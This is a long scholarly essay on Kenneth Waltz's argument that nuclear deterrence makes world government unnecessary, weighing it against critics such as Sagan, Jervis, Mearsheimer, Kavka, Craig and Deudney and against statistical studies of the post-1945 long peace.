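Waltz argued that states are therefore cautious about attacking a nuclear power. He wrote that a country can sensibly start a conventional war if success is probable, but can sensibly attack a nuclear state only if success is assured. This matches Brodie's point that even a small chance of retaliation deters when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

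The defender also usually has more at stake, because a country values its own territory more than an invader does. Waltz found the superpowers' conduct in Europe consistent with this. When Hungary rebelled in 1956, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles assured Moscow that the United States would not interfere. When Polish workers went on strike in 1980, both superpowers became careful long before fighting was a possibility. The wars they did fight were in places such as Vietnam, where neither had a vital interest, and Waltz said that deterrence does not work in such places.

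By 1988, Waltz had concluded that nuclear weapons "have banished war from the center of international politics" and that the probability of a major war between nuclear states "approaches zero".

### How this removes the dilemma

In 2010 the magazine *The National Interest* published *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, an exchange between Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan on whether to abolish nuclear weapons. Waltz recalled that Robert Hutchins and Bertrand Russell had declared world government to be the only alternative to world war. He wrote, "Instead, the alternative to world government proved to be nuclear deterrence."

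People who accepted the dilemma could either work for a world state that they had little hope of getting, or put up with anarchy and expect a nuclear war in the end. Waltz agreed that only a world state could end anarchy and that rivals would not create one. But he denied that people faced this choice, because if anarchy among nuclear states is tolerably safe, nobody needs to end it.

Waltz also made use of each government's refusal to disarm while it distrusted the other, which had defeated the Baruch Plan. Under his solution, neither has to give up anything. Each builds a nuclear force for selfish reasons, and the two forces together keep the peace. He remarked in 1981 that it was not surprising that the Soviet Union built the bomb, but it was surprising that Americans had thought the plan might persuade it not to.

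Waltz treated the old arguments about inspection as reasons to keep nuclear weapons. If every country agreed to abolish them, he wrote in 2010, a sensible government would cheat, because warheads are small and easy to hide and because others might cheat too. He expected "a mad scramble to rearm" in the next serious crisis. Morgenthau had said much the same, but concluded that disarmament required a world state.

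Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over time, though. A risk of one in a thousand each year leaves only about a 61 percent chance of getting through five centuries without one. Waltz never offered a figure, and it is unclear what he could have based one on. He admitted that nobody could guarantee that the weapons would never be used.

Waltz's fallback was that a failure of deterrence need not be the end of the world. He expected that "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would sober everyone up and quickly end the fighting. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, described the result as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets". But if leaders came to believe that a nuclear war would stop after a few warheads, they would have less reason to avoid starting one. Waltz could reasonably answer that leaders are deterred by not knowing how much damage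 they would suffer, and that nobody could be sure the fighting would stop early, but then he could not be sure of it either.

### More nuclear states

The five steps are not specific to the United States or the Soviet Union. If fear of destruction makes any government cautious, it should make India and Pakistan cautious too, and Waltz accepted this. He concluded in his 1981 paper that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "better than no spread and better than rapid spread". He counted seven nuclear states at the time and expected ten, twelve or eighteen some day.

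Waltz thought a new nuclear force had to meet the same standards that strategists had set for the superpowers' forces. It had to survive an attack, hold fire during a possible false alarm and stay under control. He thought any country able to build the weapons could manage this. He worried little about coups and civil wars, because he could not see whom a faction would target with a nuclear weapon. He also expected poor countries to save money, since a state with a second-strike force gains nothing by matching its neighbour's tanks and missiles one for one.

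A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, was a more serious danger. After Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in June 1981, Waltz judged that the raid had made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. To stop a country for good, an attacker would have to keep bombing it or occupy it, and the risk would grow with each attack because the victim might by then have a weapon or two. This is a reason to doubt that preventive attacks work, but governments might still try them.

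Waltz held to this conclusion for the rest of his life, and in 2012 he published "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb", one of his last articles. In 2010 he offered India and Pakistan as proof, writing that their 1998 nuclear tests had ensured "a prolonged peace" and that states with nuclear weapons "have never fought one another". This was wrong as stated, because Indian and Pakistani soldiers fought for weeks around Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. He could have said instead that the fighting stayed limited.

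Sagan, who debates Waltz in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, expected accidents and the habits of military organisations to make deterrence fail. Michael Krepon, a specialist in arms control, called it an unfair fight in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), because Sagan needed to be right only once and Waltz had to be right every time. More nuclear states would make this harder for Waltz, since today's nine form 36 pairs and eighteen would form 153. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, and for some that do, the weapons may prevent a conventional war that would have killed many people. But each new state also brings its own warning systems, officers and storage sites, and the fear of retaliation that Waltz relies on does not keep those from failing.

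Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that states would have time to learn to live with them. Yet according to Mearsheimer, Waltz said at a 2008 conference that "state learning is not impressive".

### Can a weapon cancel an effect of anarchy?

Waltz's critics also questioned whether his view of deterrence fit his own theory. He had argued for twenty years that wars recur because of the structure of international politics, and that the features of particular states make little difference in the long run. He defined structure by anarchy and the number of great powers, but a nuclear arsenal is a feature of a particular state, like its army or its constitution. If arsenals can abolish great-power war while anarchy stays the same, structure may have less influence on war than he had claimed.

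Waltz answered the objection directly in 1988. "A unit-level change has dramatically reduced a structural effect," he wrote, where a unit is a single state. Anarchy still makes states arm, suspect each other and compete, and war is still possible. But Waltz had always described anarchy as only a pressure on states, which other causes can add to or work against, so nuclear deterrence can make war less likely even though the pressure is as strong as before.

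This makes the theory consistent, but it also limits what the theory can claim. In 1959 Waltz ridiculed the idea that a new weapon could end war, because he thought the effects of anarchy would always prevail. Once he accepts that nuclear weapons can overcome those effects, a reader may ask what else could. Some people argue that democracy, trade or international institutions can, and Waltz can no longer dismiss them just by pointing out that they leave anarchy in place. He has to show with evidence that they are weaker than the fear of nuclear destruction, which may well be true.

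Waltz could also have replied that mutual assured destruction resembles a structure more than it does a constitution or a ruling party. It is a relation between two states, and neither can escape it alone because each one's vulnerability depends on the other's weapons. It also affects every government in much the same way, whatever its ideology. But this reply would have required him to add weapons technology to his definition of structure, which he preferred to keep short.

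### Explaining states or advising them

John Mearsheimer, the other leading neorealist, found a different weakness in Waltz's theory, which holds that a sensible state guards its position and rarely starts a war because other states will combine to stop it. But Napoleonic France, Germany under both the Kaiser and Hitler, and imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions, which Waltz regarded as folly. Theorists who share his view that anarchy rewards caution are called defensive realists. As Rendall (2022) notes, they often trace aggression to ideology or domestic politics, which their critics consider an ad hoc fix. Mearsheimer concluded that Waltz's theory works best as advice on how states should behave. He meant this partly as a compliment, and compared Waltz with Adam Smith, who argued for free trade when hardly any government practised it.

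The charge that great powers have often been reckless matters for deterrence because it casts doubt on whether all of them would be careful with nuclear weapons. Waltz answered that "deterrence does not depend on rationality. It depends on fear." Reckless leaders in the past could tell themselves that defeat would be distant and bearable, but a leader who faces a nuclear state cannot easily believe this, and does not need to be a skilled strategist to be frightened.

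This answer is good but incomplete, because it leaves Waltz without the mechanism he used elsewhere. There he assumed that the international system punishes states that blunder and that the survivors copy those that do well, without assuming that states are rational. The first serious nuclear error might destroy the states that were supposed to learn from it, so deterrence can't work by this kind of trial and error and instead requires leaders to fear something that has never happened.

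Mearsheimer added that if some states may be reckless, the careful ones should want to be much stronger than their rivals and should sometimes attack first. He thought a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than what followed. Waltz could reply that extra strength is useless and attacking first is suicidal when the rival already has a second-strike force, but this reply is much weaker when the rival does not have one yet.

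Craig criticizes both men on the same grounds. Neorealists say that they explain international politics and do not preach about it, partly because preaching would be useless if the system decides the outcome. In 2004 Waltz dismissed complaints that his theory ignored morality, saying that addressing them would be like adding a warning about falling off tall buildings to a theory of gravity. Craig observes that Waltz had been giving this sort of warning since 1981, when he began recommending policies that he believed would make nuclear war less likely.

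Mearsheimer's position is more awkward, because his advice on nuclear war conflicts with his theory. That theory, offensive realism, holds that great powers seek as much power as they can get because that is the surest way to survive. Such states should not accept mutual vulnerability, and Mearsheimer has sided with Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that great powers are right to seek nuclear superiority. But he has also said that nobody in their right mind would start a war that might become nuclear. In 2022, warning against Western policy in Ukraine, he compared the risk to a gun with a hundred chambers and five bullets. Yet Craig points out that offensive realism predicts the United States would try to defeat Russia decisively. Karkour (2026) notes that the theory has always contained some advice, since Mearsheimer says in its opening pages that it explains how states "should behave"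 under anarchy.

Waltz's policy recommendations do not contradict his theory, so Craig's criticism does less damage to him. A theory that describes the pressures on states can also be used to identify policies that would destroy them. But Waltz cannot treat the peace as automatic if it depends on governments accepting advice. In that case, "keep a second-strike force and stop there" is a proposal, just as "form a world state" was. It is far easier to follow, because a government can do so without trusting anyone, but governments may still refuse.

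### Jervis and the governments that did not listen

They did largely refuse, and the political scientist Robert Jervis took this more seriously than Waltz did. The two agreed on the essentials. Waltz drew on Jervis's earlier work on how some weapons let a state protect itself without threatening its neighbours. Stephen Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* lists both among the scholars who refined the thesis of the nuclear revolution, which is that second-strike forces changed world politics by making victory in a great war impossible.

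In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis treated mutual vulnerability as a fact that neither superpower could change. If so, the two should stay at peace, crises between them should be rare, and neither should care much who has more warheads. The peace had held, and serious crises had become less frequent after 1962. But both governments still cared who had more warheads. American planners looked for ways to destroy Soviet missiles and to fight a nuclear war in stages, and in July 1980 President Carter signed a directive that provided for a limited and perhaps prolonged nuclear war.

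Waltz knew all this and attributed it to human error and folly. He thought that planners draw up options because that is their job, and that presidents will ignore those options in a real crisis. He also thought the surplus weapons did little harm, since a country with a secure force need not respond to them. Jervis, who had made his name studying how leaders misread one another, was more worried, because a president who believes that a larger arsenal gives him an advantage may take a bigger risk in a crisis, even if he is wrong.

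Surplus weapons are also harmless only if they cannot find and destroy the other side's weapons. Waltz acknowledged in 1981 that arms races become very hard to avoid when each side thinks the other's forces are meant for fighting a war. By then both superpowers were deploying missiles accurate enough to threaten each other's missile silos.

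## Whether mutual fear can do the work of a government

When Waltz called nuclear deterrence the alternative to world government, he was treating it as a substitute that produces the effects people want from a government. Such substitutes are usually partial. Medieval merchants who traded beyond the reach of any court relied on reputation to keep one another honest. Reputation worked well between regular partners but did little for a merchant cheated by a stranger he would never meet again.

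The people who demanded a world state in 1945 mainly wanted to prevent nuclear war, and most of them would have accepted a substitute that did only that. But governments keep the peace partly by doing other things, such as deciding who owns a disputed field before the neighbours fight over it. A substitute that doesn't do those things may not keep the peace for long.

### What a sovereign supplies

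Hobbes's sovereign protects each subject from attack, assures him that the others are restrained, settles disputes, and provides a remedy when someone breaks the law. Mutual vulnerability provides some of these benefits.

Mutual fear protects nuclear states fairly well. Craig, who wants a world state, said in an interview with E-International Relations (2024) that since 1945 no state had attacked a nuclear power to threaten its survival. But a police force also protects people who own no weapons. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded in 2022, and NATO governments, wary of Russia's nuclear weapons, did not send troops to defend it. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, cites that war as a reason to think a world government could be preferable to separate states.

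Assurance is the function of government that mutual vulnerability performs best. Hobbes's individuals arm because they can't tell what their neighbours intend. Under a government they don't need to know, because everyone can see that murderers are punished. Second-strike forces give two nuclear states a similar assurance, since neither has to trust the other's intentions if it can trust the other's wish to survive. But nuclear states, unlike subjects protected by a police force, have to keep their weapons ready and could use them on any day. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* describes this peace as depending on "a daily act of restraint". It cites as some reassurance the variety of governments, totalitarian and democratic, anxious and secure, that have managed this restraint for decades.

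Fear of nuclear war gives India and Pakistan a reason not to fight a large war over Kashmir, but it does not settle the dispute over who should govern it, and in practice it favours whoever already holds the land. The Finnish philosopher Juha Räikkä raised a related worry in a review of Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He would have found it hard to approve of a deterrent that prevented every war, because war has sometimes been a means to justice or self-determination. But he thought deterrence had prevented very few wars, so he did not press the point.

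Fear can at least push governments to bargain. In 1962 it helped produce a deal in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

Deterrence differs most from a government when restraint fails. Governments fail to prevent many murders every year, and the legal order survives because the police arrest the killer and everyone else carries on. If deterrence fails between great powers, the remedy is retaliation, which restores nothing to the victim and may kill people in countries that had no part in the quarrel. Deterrence between great powers therefore has to work nearly every time, whereas a government can be worth having even if it is quite bad at preventing crime.

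### A nuclear Leviathan

The Dutch international relations scholar Godfried van Benthem van den Bergh nevertheless thought nuclear weapons could act between great powers much as a monopoly of violence acts within a state. In his doctoral thesis, *Nuclear Weapons and Global Integration*, he argued that the great powers could develop a "global pacification regime" as "a rudimentary equivalent to the monopoly of violence at the state level".

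He took the comparison from the German sociologist Norbert Elias, who had studied how European states formed. Feudal lords fought one another until a few had eliminated the rest and each held a monopoly on force and taxation over a large territory. Their subjects then had to behave more peacefully, and in time self-control became a habit. Elias saw the Cold War as the last and largest of these contests. Van Benthem van den Bergh (2012) recalls in *Norbert Elias and the human condition* that Elias told him in the 1980s there was still a fifty percent chance of nuclear war.

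Elias had written that rival groups are trapped in such a struggle when none of them can appeal to "any superior force or to a binding code of self-restraint". On this wording, a code of self-restraint might be enough on its own, and van Benthem van den Bergh believed that nuclear weapons had created one. In his account, the superpowers learned in the Cuban crisis that neither could predict where a confrontation would lead, so they tried to avoid crises altogether by respecting what the other regarded as vital. During the Vietnam War, for example, the United States limited its bombing of the North, and the Soviet Union supported North Vietnam without sending troops. The two governments also set up a hot line and signed treaties on testing, missile defence and the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that this cooperation made it possible for Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to end the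 rivalry peacefully.

He preferred to speak of mutual restraint instead of deterrence, because each government had come to see its own arsenal as at least as dangerous as its rival's. This makes the comparison with Hobbes more than a figure of speech. Hobbes's sovereign replaces people's fear of each other with fear of a power that stands over them all, without teaching them to trust one another. Nuclear war can have a similar effect if both governments fear it more than they fear losing to each other. Nikita Khrushchev came close to this idea during the Cuban crisis, when he wrote to President Kennedy that they were pulling on two ends of a knotted rope and might tighten the knot until neither could untie it.

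The comparison becomes stronger if a large nuclear attack would ruin the attacker even without retaliation. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, draws on research suggesting that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and devastate food production for years. Destroying an enemy's missiles in a first strike would not remove this danger. Leaders who believed this would expect a penalty that did not depend on any rival's forces, which is about as close as nuclear weapons come to an impartial sovereign. But the prospect would not deter a small attack, and the penalty would hardly be just, since it would also fall on countries that had attacked no one.

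Even at its best, nuclear deterrence has only one punishment, whereas a government can warn, fine or imprison, and can match the penalty to the offence. Nobody believes that a border skirmish will bring the same penalty as an invasion, so mutual fear protects vital interests and leaves the rest to ordinary power politics.

Van Benthem van den Bergh also made his claim conditional on governments giving up pre-nuclear ideas about strategy and no longer seeking superiority through projects such as Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. He argued in *The Taming of the Great Nuclear Powers* (2009) that the United States and Russia could get the same benefits from drastically smaller arsenals, and later suggested that between 100 and 1,000 warheads each might be enough. These recommendations are sensible, but nuclear deterrence works properly only if governments understand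 it, whereas a king's subjects obey him whether or not they understand how monarchies form. Jervis had found that governments often did not act as if they understood deterrence.

The conditions may matter less than he feared, since he believed the superpowers had behaved cautiously after 1962 even while their strategists kept talking about victory. He admitted there was still a very small chance of something going wrong.

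One can also object that mutual fear doesn't create order in the political sense. Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which depends on instruments. *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons* (Harrington, 2016) draws on Arendt to criticize Waltz for treating weapons that endanger everyone as a way to make states safer, and therefore as good. A government that people accept can usually rule without hurting anyone, and its laws survive if it loses a few policemen, but a balance of missiles has no comparable support. Fear could still prevent war, but the objection explains why even a long nuclear peace might never grow into anything like a government.

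### Kavka and the argument from Hobbes

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the case for replacing mutual fear with an actual government a name, the Nuclear World Government Argument. Kavka (1987), in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government*, used the name for the extension of Hobbes's argument from people to nuclear-armed states, and recalled that Hobbes's sovereign was meant to let people prosper by cooperating as well as to keep them safe. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

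1. People who can kill one another, with no common power over them, can be neither secure nor prosperous.
2. States with nuclear weapons are in the same position with respect to one another.
3. Only a sovereign with enough power to make and enforce law can get them out of it.
4. Life under that sovereign would be better than remaining where they are.

If all four are true, nuclear-armed states need a world government.

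Deterrence theorists attack the second premise. Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth if necessary, and nuclear weapons let a small state do something similar to a large one. But a country with missile submarines can retaliate even after losing its capital and its government, whereas a murdered man can't. So the premise may be false for an old nuclear power with a second-strike force and true for a new one whose few weapons sit on a known airfield.

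The part about prosperity is an even weaker argument for a world state, because countries have traded profitably for centuries without one. But they have cooperated badly on some other problems, such as the environmental crisis, which Sætra gives as a second reason for considering a world government. Nuclear weapons don't help with these problems, because no government can plausibly threaten a nuclear strike on a country for burning coal, for example.

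In the book Räikkä reviewed, Kavka considered world government, unilateral disarmament and missile defences as alternatives to deterrence. He regarded world government as plainly unrealistic and rejected unilateral disarmament because of the Soviet threat. He thought mutual disarmament was the only sensible alternative in the long run, and he was willing to permit deterrence in the meantime if governments genuinely worked towards mutual disarmament.

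Calling world government unrealistic does not refute the argument for it. Morgenthau also thought it unrealistic, and concluded that the world was in a trap. Kavka can avoid that conclusion only if states can disarm together without a sovereign to verify and enforce the agreement, which would mean rejecting the third premise.

Kavka had a moral reason for wanting to leave deterrence behind eventually. Most citizens think it right for a court to sentence a murderer, but a government that retaliates after deterrence has failed kills millions of people without saving the ones it meant to protect. Kavka thought it was normally wrong to intend such an act, yet the intention might prevent the war, so he concluded that we could neither accept nor reject deterrence on moral grounds. Räikkä replied that governments may not have this intention, because they may never have decided whether they would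 retaliate. That may well be right, but it makes nuclear retaliation look even less like law enforcement, since governments normally decide in advance to punish murder.

### Craig's monopoly and Deudney's union

Craig defends the third premise because he thinks only a world state that takes possession of all nuclear weapons can rule out nuclear war for good. He grants that creating one would be dangerous, since the nuclear powers owe some of their present stability to the weapons, and an attempt to transform the system could start the war it was meant to prevent. In the 2024 interview he conceded that world government looked like "a total impossibility", but said that people who reject it should admit to being "OK with eventually exterminating ourselves".

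That does not follow, because someone who rejects a world state may believe that the yearly risk can fall far enough to keep the total risk small, or that another arrangement would reduce the risk with fewer drawbacks.

Deudney has spent much of his career working out such an arrangement. He agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons make anarchy among states too dangerous, and he regards deterrence, even with arms control added, as a modest reform of a system that needs a revolution. But he also fears a world state. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own subjects, and a government of the whole world could do so with nobody outside to interfere. He thinks a world government would not need to look like the states we know, because they built strong central authorities partly to fight foreign enemies, which a world government would not have.

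Deudney's model is a constitution in which the members restrain one another. He proposes a nuclear union that would forbid anyone, including its own institutions, to possess deployed nuclear weapons. States would count and gradually reduce the world's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, open their weapons laboratories to one another, and require more than one official to approve any use of nuclear weapons. Courts could try individual leaders for violations, and members could leave the union.

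Instead of a central army, each member would keep a "recessed deterrent", the means to rebuild nuclear weapons, stored at isolated, heavily protected sites that the others could monitor. Deudney says the purpose is to "lengthen the fuse", the time between deciding to use a nuclear weapon and having one to use.

Suppose that rebuilding takes sixty days and a government secretly begins. If monitors notice after ten days and the other governments start at once, the cheating government will have nuclear weapons ten days before they do. To gain from this, it would have to destroy all their protected sites in that time or frighten them into giving up. If even one site survived, the cheating government could expect retaliation a week or two later. Second-strike forces deter by the same logic, but on a scale of minutes rather than days. A government that had hidden finished bombs would be more dangerous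 because its lead would be the full sixty days. Its rivals' sites would have to hold out that long while it threatened their cities.

The union would therefore still depend on fear of retaliation. It would give governments more time than today's deterrence does, since a false alarm would start a rebuilding programme that officials could call off. But in a serious crisis, each government might start rebuilding because it expected the others to. Waltz predicted this scramble after any agreement to disarm. It is unclear whether the extra weeks would calm such a crisis or give it longer to develop.

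### Who would be in charge

Craig objects instead that the United States would dominate the union. He takes the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning, because Stalin cared less about how the international agency was described on paper than about who would run it. In 2012 Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry called for American leadership towards a "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig expects that neither Russia nor China would disarm under a body that the United States dominated, and that Deudney would not want the United States to disarm under one that Russian and Chinese officials dominated.

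A liberal union without Russia and China would need its own army and nuclear weapons to face them. It would then be one more armed power in an anarchic world and would need a chain of command like any other. Craig sees two ways to bring the remaining powers in. The union's supporters could wait for them to become liberal, but that might never happen, and the supporters call the problem urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join, at a great risk of war. If it succeeded, it would have created the hierarchical world state that Deudney wants to avoid.

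The criticism works well against the 2012 plan but less well against Deudney's later version. In that version, he gives the United States no special position, the storage sites are alike in every member state, and states without nuclear weapons could begin some of the work themselves. Craig also assumed in his argument that only the United States was powerful enough to lead. By 2024 he was describing American preponderance as a subject of debate, though several strong powers would not necessarily agree more easily.

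Craig's own proposal has the same problem, but worse. He says that a world state must come from compromise among the great powers, and that they will refuse one that any of them controls. But somebody has to command its nuclear weapons, which would be the only ones on earth. A state that lost influence in Deudney's union could leave and rebuild its arsenal. It would not have that option in Craig's world state, so it has even more reason not to join.

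### Civil war and despotism

Defenders of deterrence add that a world state might not be peaceful. Waltz expected the prospect of a world state to lead countries to prepare for a world civil war. He also pointed out that some of the worst bloodshed of the nineteenth century took place within countries, including China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed as many as 20 million people by some estimates. A monopoly of force did not prevent these wars, because rebels broke it. Rebels against a world state might capture some of its nuclear weapons or build their own. The state would need far fewer warheads than the great powers have now, so such a war might do less damage than one fought with today's arsenals. But that would be true only if the war ended before the factions built more.

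The other danger is a tyranny that nobody can escape. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's government, and people fleeing other dictatorships have usually had somewhere to go. Under a world state there would be no foreign armies and nowhere to flee. Deudney reports that the early advocates, who knew this, proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

The greater one of these dangers is, the smaller the other, so critics of a world state cannot count both at full strength. Immanuel Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, and Elias likewise doubted that any power could hold the whole world against revolts for long. If they are right, a world tyranny would be temporary, though it might end in a terrible war. A government strong enough to prevent that war would also be the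 most able to make its tyranny last.

One way to reduce the danger is to give a world authority only the governance of nuclear weapons and leave everything else with states, as the philosopher Francis Cheneval proposes. But if that authority holds the only nuclear weapons, nobody can easily stop it from expanding its powers, and if it has none, it may be unable to make a nuclear state obey. Craig accepts the first risk and Deudney the second. Craig takes the threat of tyranny seriously, but he would rather look for ways to restrain a world state than rely on a weaker arrangement that he thinks cannot work.

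Deterrence itself is already reducing liberty, though far less than a world despotism would. A president who may have minutes to respond to an attack can't consult a legislature, and Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made the governments that own them more secretive and more like monarchies.

### Weighing the two risks

The comparison depends on quantities that nobody has measured. One is the yearly chance of nuclear war under deterrence, including whether it is rising or falling. Another is the chance that a world state would turn tyrannical or break apart, which is even harder to estimate because there has never been one. The nearest evidence is the record of large empires and federations, but all of them had outsiders to trade with, fear and learn from, and a world state would have none.

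The risk of moving from deterrence to a world state also matters. Suppose the change carried a one-in-ten chance of causing a nuclear war, and afterwards reduced the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point. It would take about a century for the lower yearly risk to make up for the danger of the change. Someone who cares mostly about the next few decades could therefore reasonably prefer deterrence, while someone who accepts the same probabilities but takes a longer view could prefer a world state.

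The choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be, and for whom. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) objected to the Cold War habit of asking whether it was better to be "red or dead", because the choice between nuclear war and Soviet domination would also affect people in other countries and future generations. If a nuclear war could end the human race, even a small chance of it matters a great deal. A world tyranny would also harm future generations if it lasted, so its likely duration may matter more than its cruelty at any one time.

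Only some of these outcomes can be undone. States that live under deterrence can still form a union or a world state later, if they survive. They could probably leave a loose union of Deudney's kind. Leaving a world state that had all the weapons might be impossible, which is a reason to want much better evidence before creating one. But each year spent waiting for that evidence carries a risk of nuclear war.

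## What the absence of great-power war since 1945 shows

Any estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war has to start from the record since 1945. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists nine wars between 1816 and 1945 with great powers on both sides, and only one since then, in Korea, where China fought the United States, Britain and France. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and no two nuclear-armed great powers have openly gone to war.

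Deterrence theorists credit nuclear weapons with preventing great-power war since 1945, but the dates alone can't show what kept the peace. The bomb was invented at about the same time as the Second World War killed some fifty million people, destroyed the regimes that started it, and left only two countries strong enough to start another.

### Gaddis's list of causes

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its name in a 1986 article, "The Long Peace". In a passage quoted in an essay on E-International Relations, he acknowledged its "protracted and devastating limited wars", revolutions and ethnic violence, and asked whether calling it peace was a stretch. He wanted to explain why two superpowers with opposed ideologies and so many crises had never fought each other.

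Gaddis proposed several causes. Like Waltz, he thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and traded little, so they had less to quarrel about than neighbours do. Neither country's domestic politics pushed it towards war. From the 1960s, satellites let each government count the other's missiles, which eased fears of a surprise attack. Each government gradually gave up hope of destroying the other's system. The two governments also kept to unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and tolerating oddities like the Western garrison in Berlin.

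He thought many Cold War crises would have led to war in an earlier age, and that the nuclear deterrent was why they didn't. Some of his other causes partly depend on the deterrent, since fear of nuclear war was a good reason to keep to the unwritten rules. But the distance between the two countries had nothing to do with the bomb, and if causes like that were enough to prevent a war, the bomb was unnecessary.

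### Would the memory of war have been enough?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that nuclear weapons were not needed to keep the peace between the superpowers. According to the paper, both superpowers remembered the Second World War with horror and were largely satisfied with what they had won in it. Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over invasion. Both governments also believed that a small war between them could easily grow into a long and terrible one, with or without nuclear weapons.

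The hardest question for Mueller is why the Soviet army did not invade Western Europe. Winston Churchill said in 1950 that only the bomb prevented it. Mueller argued that even if the Soviet Union had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising as it had after Pearl Harbor. Stalin knew what American industry could do, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots during the war. The huge American lead in atomic weapons did not stop Stalin from at least acquiescing in the invasion of South Korea.

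Mueller compared a nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the fifth, and argued that people who are reasonably happy with their lives will do neither.

Jervis replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, that most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War and many later prospered, while the Allies were better off for having fought than they would have been under Hitler. At least one side can hope to profit from a conventional war and to win it quickly, as Germany did against France in 1940 and Israel did in 1967. Memories of a long war won't deter a leader who expects a short one. If a conventional war goes badly, there is usually time to negotiate before the damage becomes unbearable, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both countries within hours.

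Jervis and Mueller disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jervis accepted that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, though he noted that satisfied states have gone to war when each one's idea of security threatened the other. Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons would probably make a major war less likely if another Hitler came to power or an unprecedented crisis broke out in Central Europe. He called this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity", but insurance against a world war is worth having even if such a war is unlikely in any given year.

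Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, but the two explanations make different predictions about governments that are dissatisfied or expect a quick victory. Mueller's reasons for peace don't apply to such governments, so if he is right, they should be nearly as willing to attack a nuclear state as any other state of similar strength. If Jervis is right, they should avoid attacking a nuclear state, or stop well short of threatening its survival. The best evidence would therefore come from enemies with an unresolved territorial dispute, especially if they fought both before and after they had nuclear weapons.

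### How unusual the quiet has been

The peace may also need less explaining than it seems to. Siverson and Ward cite the political scientist Jack Levy, who estimated from the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without a great-power war was about 0.5 percent. But when Siverson and Ward counted the years that each pair of great powers had spent at peace since 1816, they found that about a third of those years began a stretch of at least 42 years of peace between the pair.

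Their test is easier to pass than Levy's because it takes one pair at a time and includes friendly pairs, whereas the long peace was supposed to hold among all the great powers at once. The baseline also matters, because great powers fought each other far more often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries than in the nineteenth. War between them had therefore become less frequent before anyone had nuclear weapons, as Mueller would expect.

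The computer scientist Aaron Clauset ran the best-known test of whether anything changed after 1945. He used the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. The sizes of the larger ones follow a power law, which means most are fairly small and a few are enormous. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) shows how strange this is by imagining that people's heights followed a power law. Most Americans would be dwarfs, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of them could pass many dwarfs in a row and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

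Clauset counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the 95 wars on his list. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the wars' real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the whole list. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

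In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) concluded that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, the required time would have been only a few decades shorter.

This method tests whether a period this quiet would be likely somewhere in 181 years, but the invention of the bomb is a reason to look specifically at the years after 1945. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the whole period, there would be about a 10 percent chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years, so the low count is weak evidence of a change.

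The more serious limitation is that Clauset counted wars between any two states. Nuclear deterrence could not have prevented the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, because neither country had nuclear weapons. Even if deterrence had ended war between nuclear states, the worldwide count might barely have changed. Clauset told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a change might be detectable in fewer years with a model that included who fought, where and why.

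The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the same database in his book *Only the Dead* (2019) and found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts, leaving aside the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. Nuclear weapons are a poor explanation for that fall, because it came more than forty years after Hiroshima.

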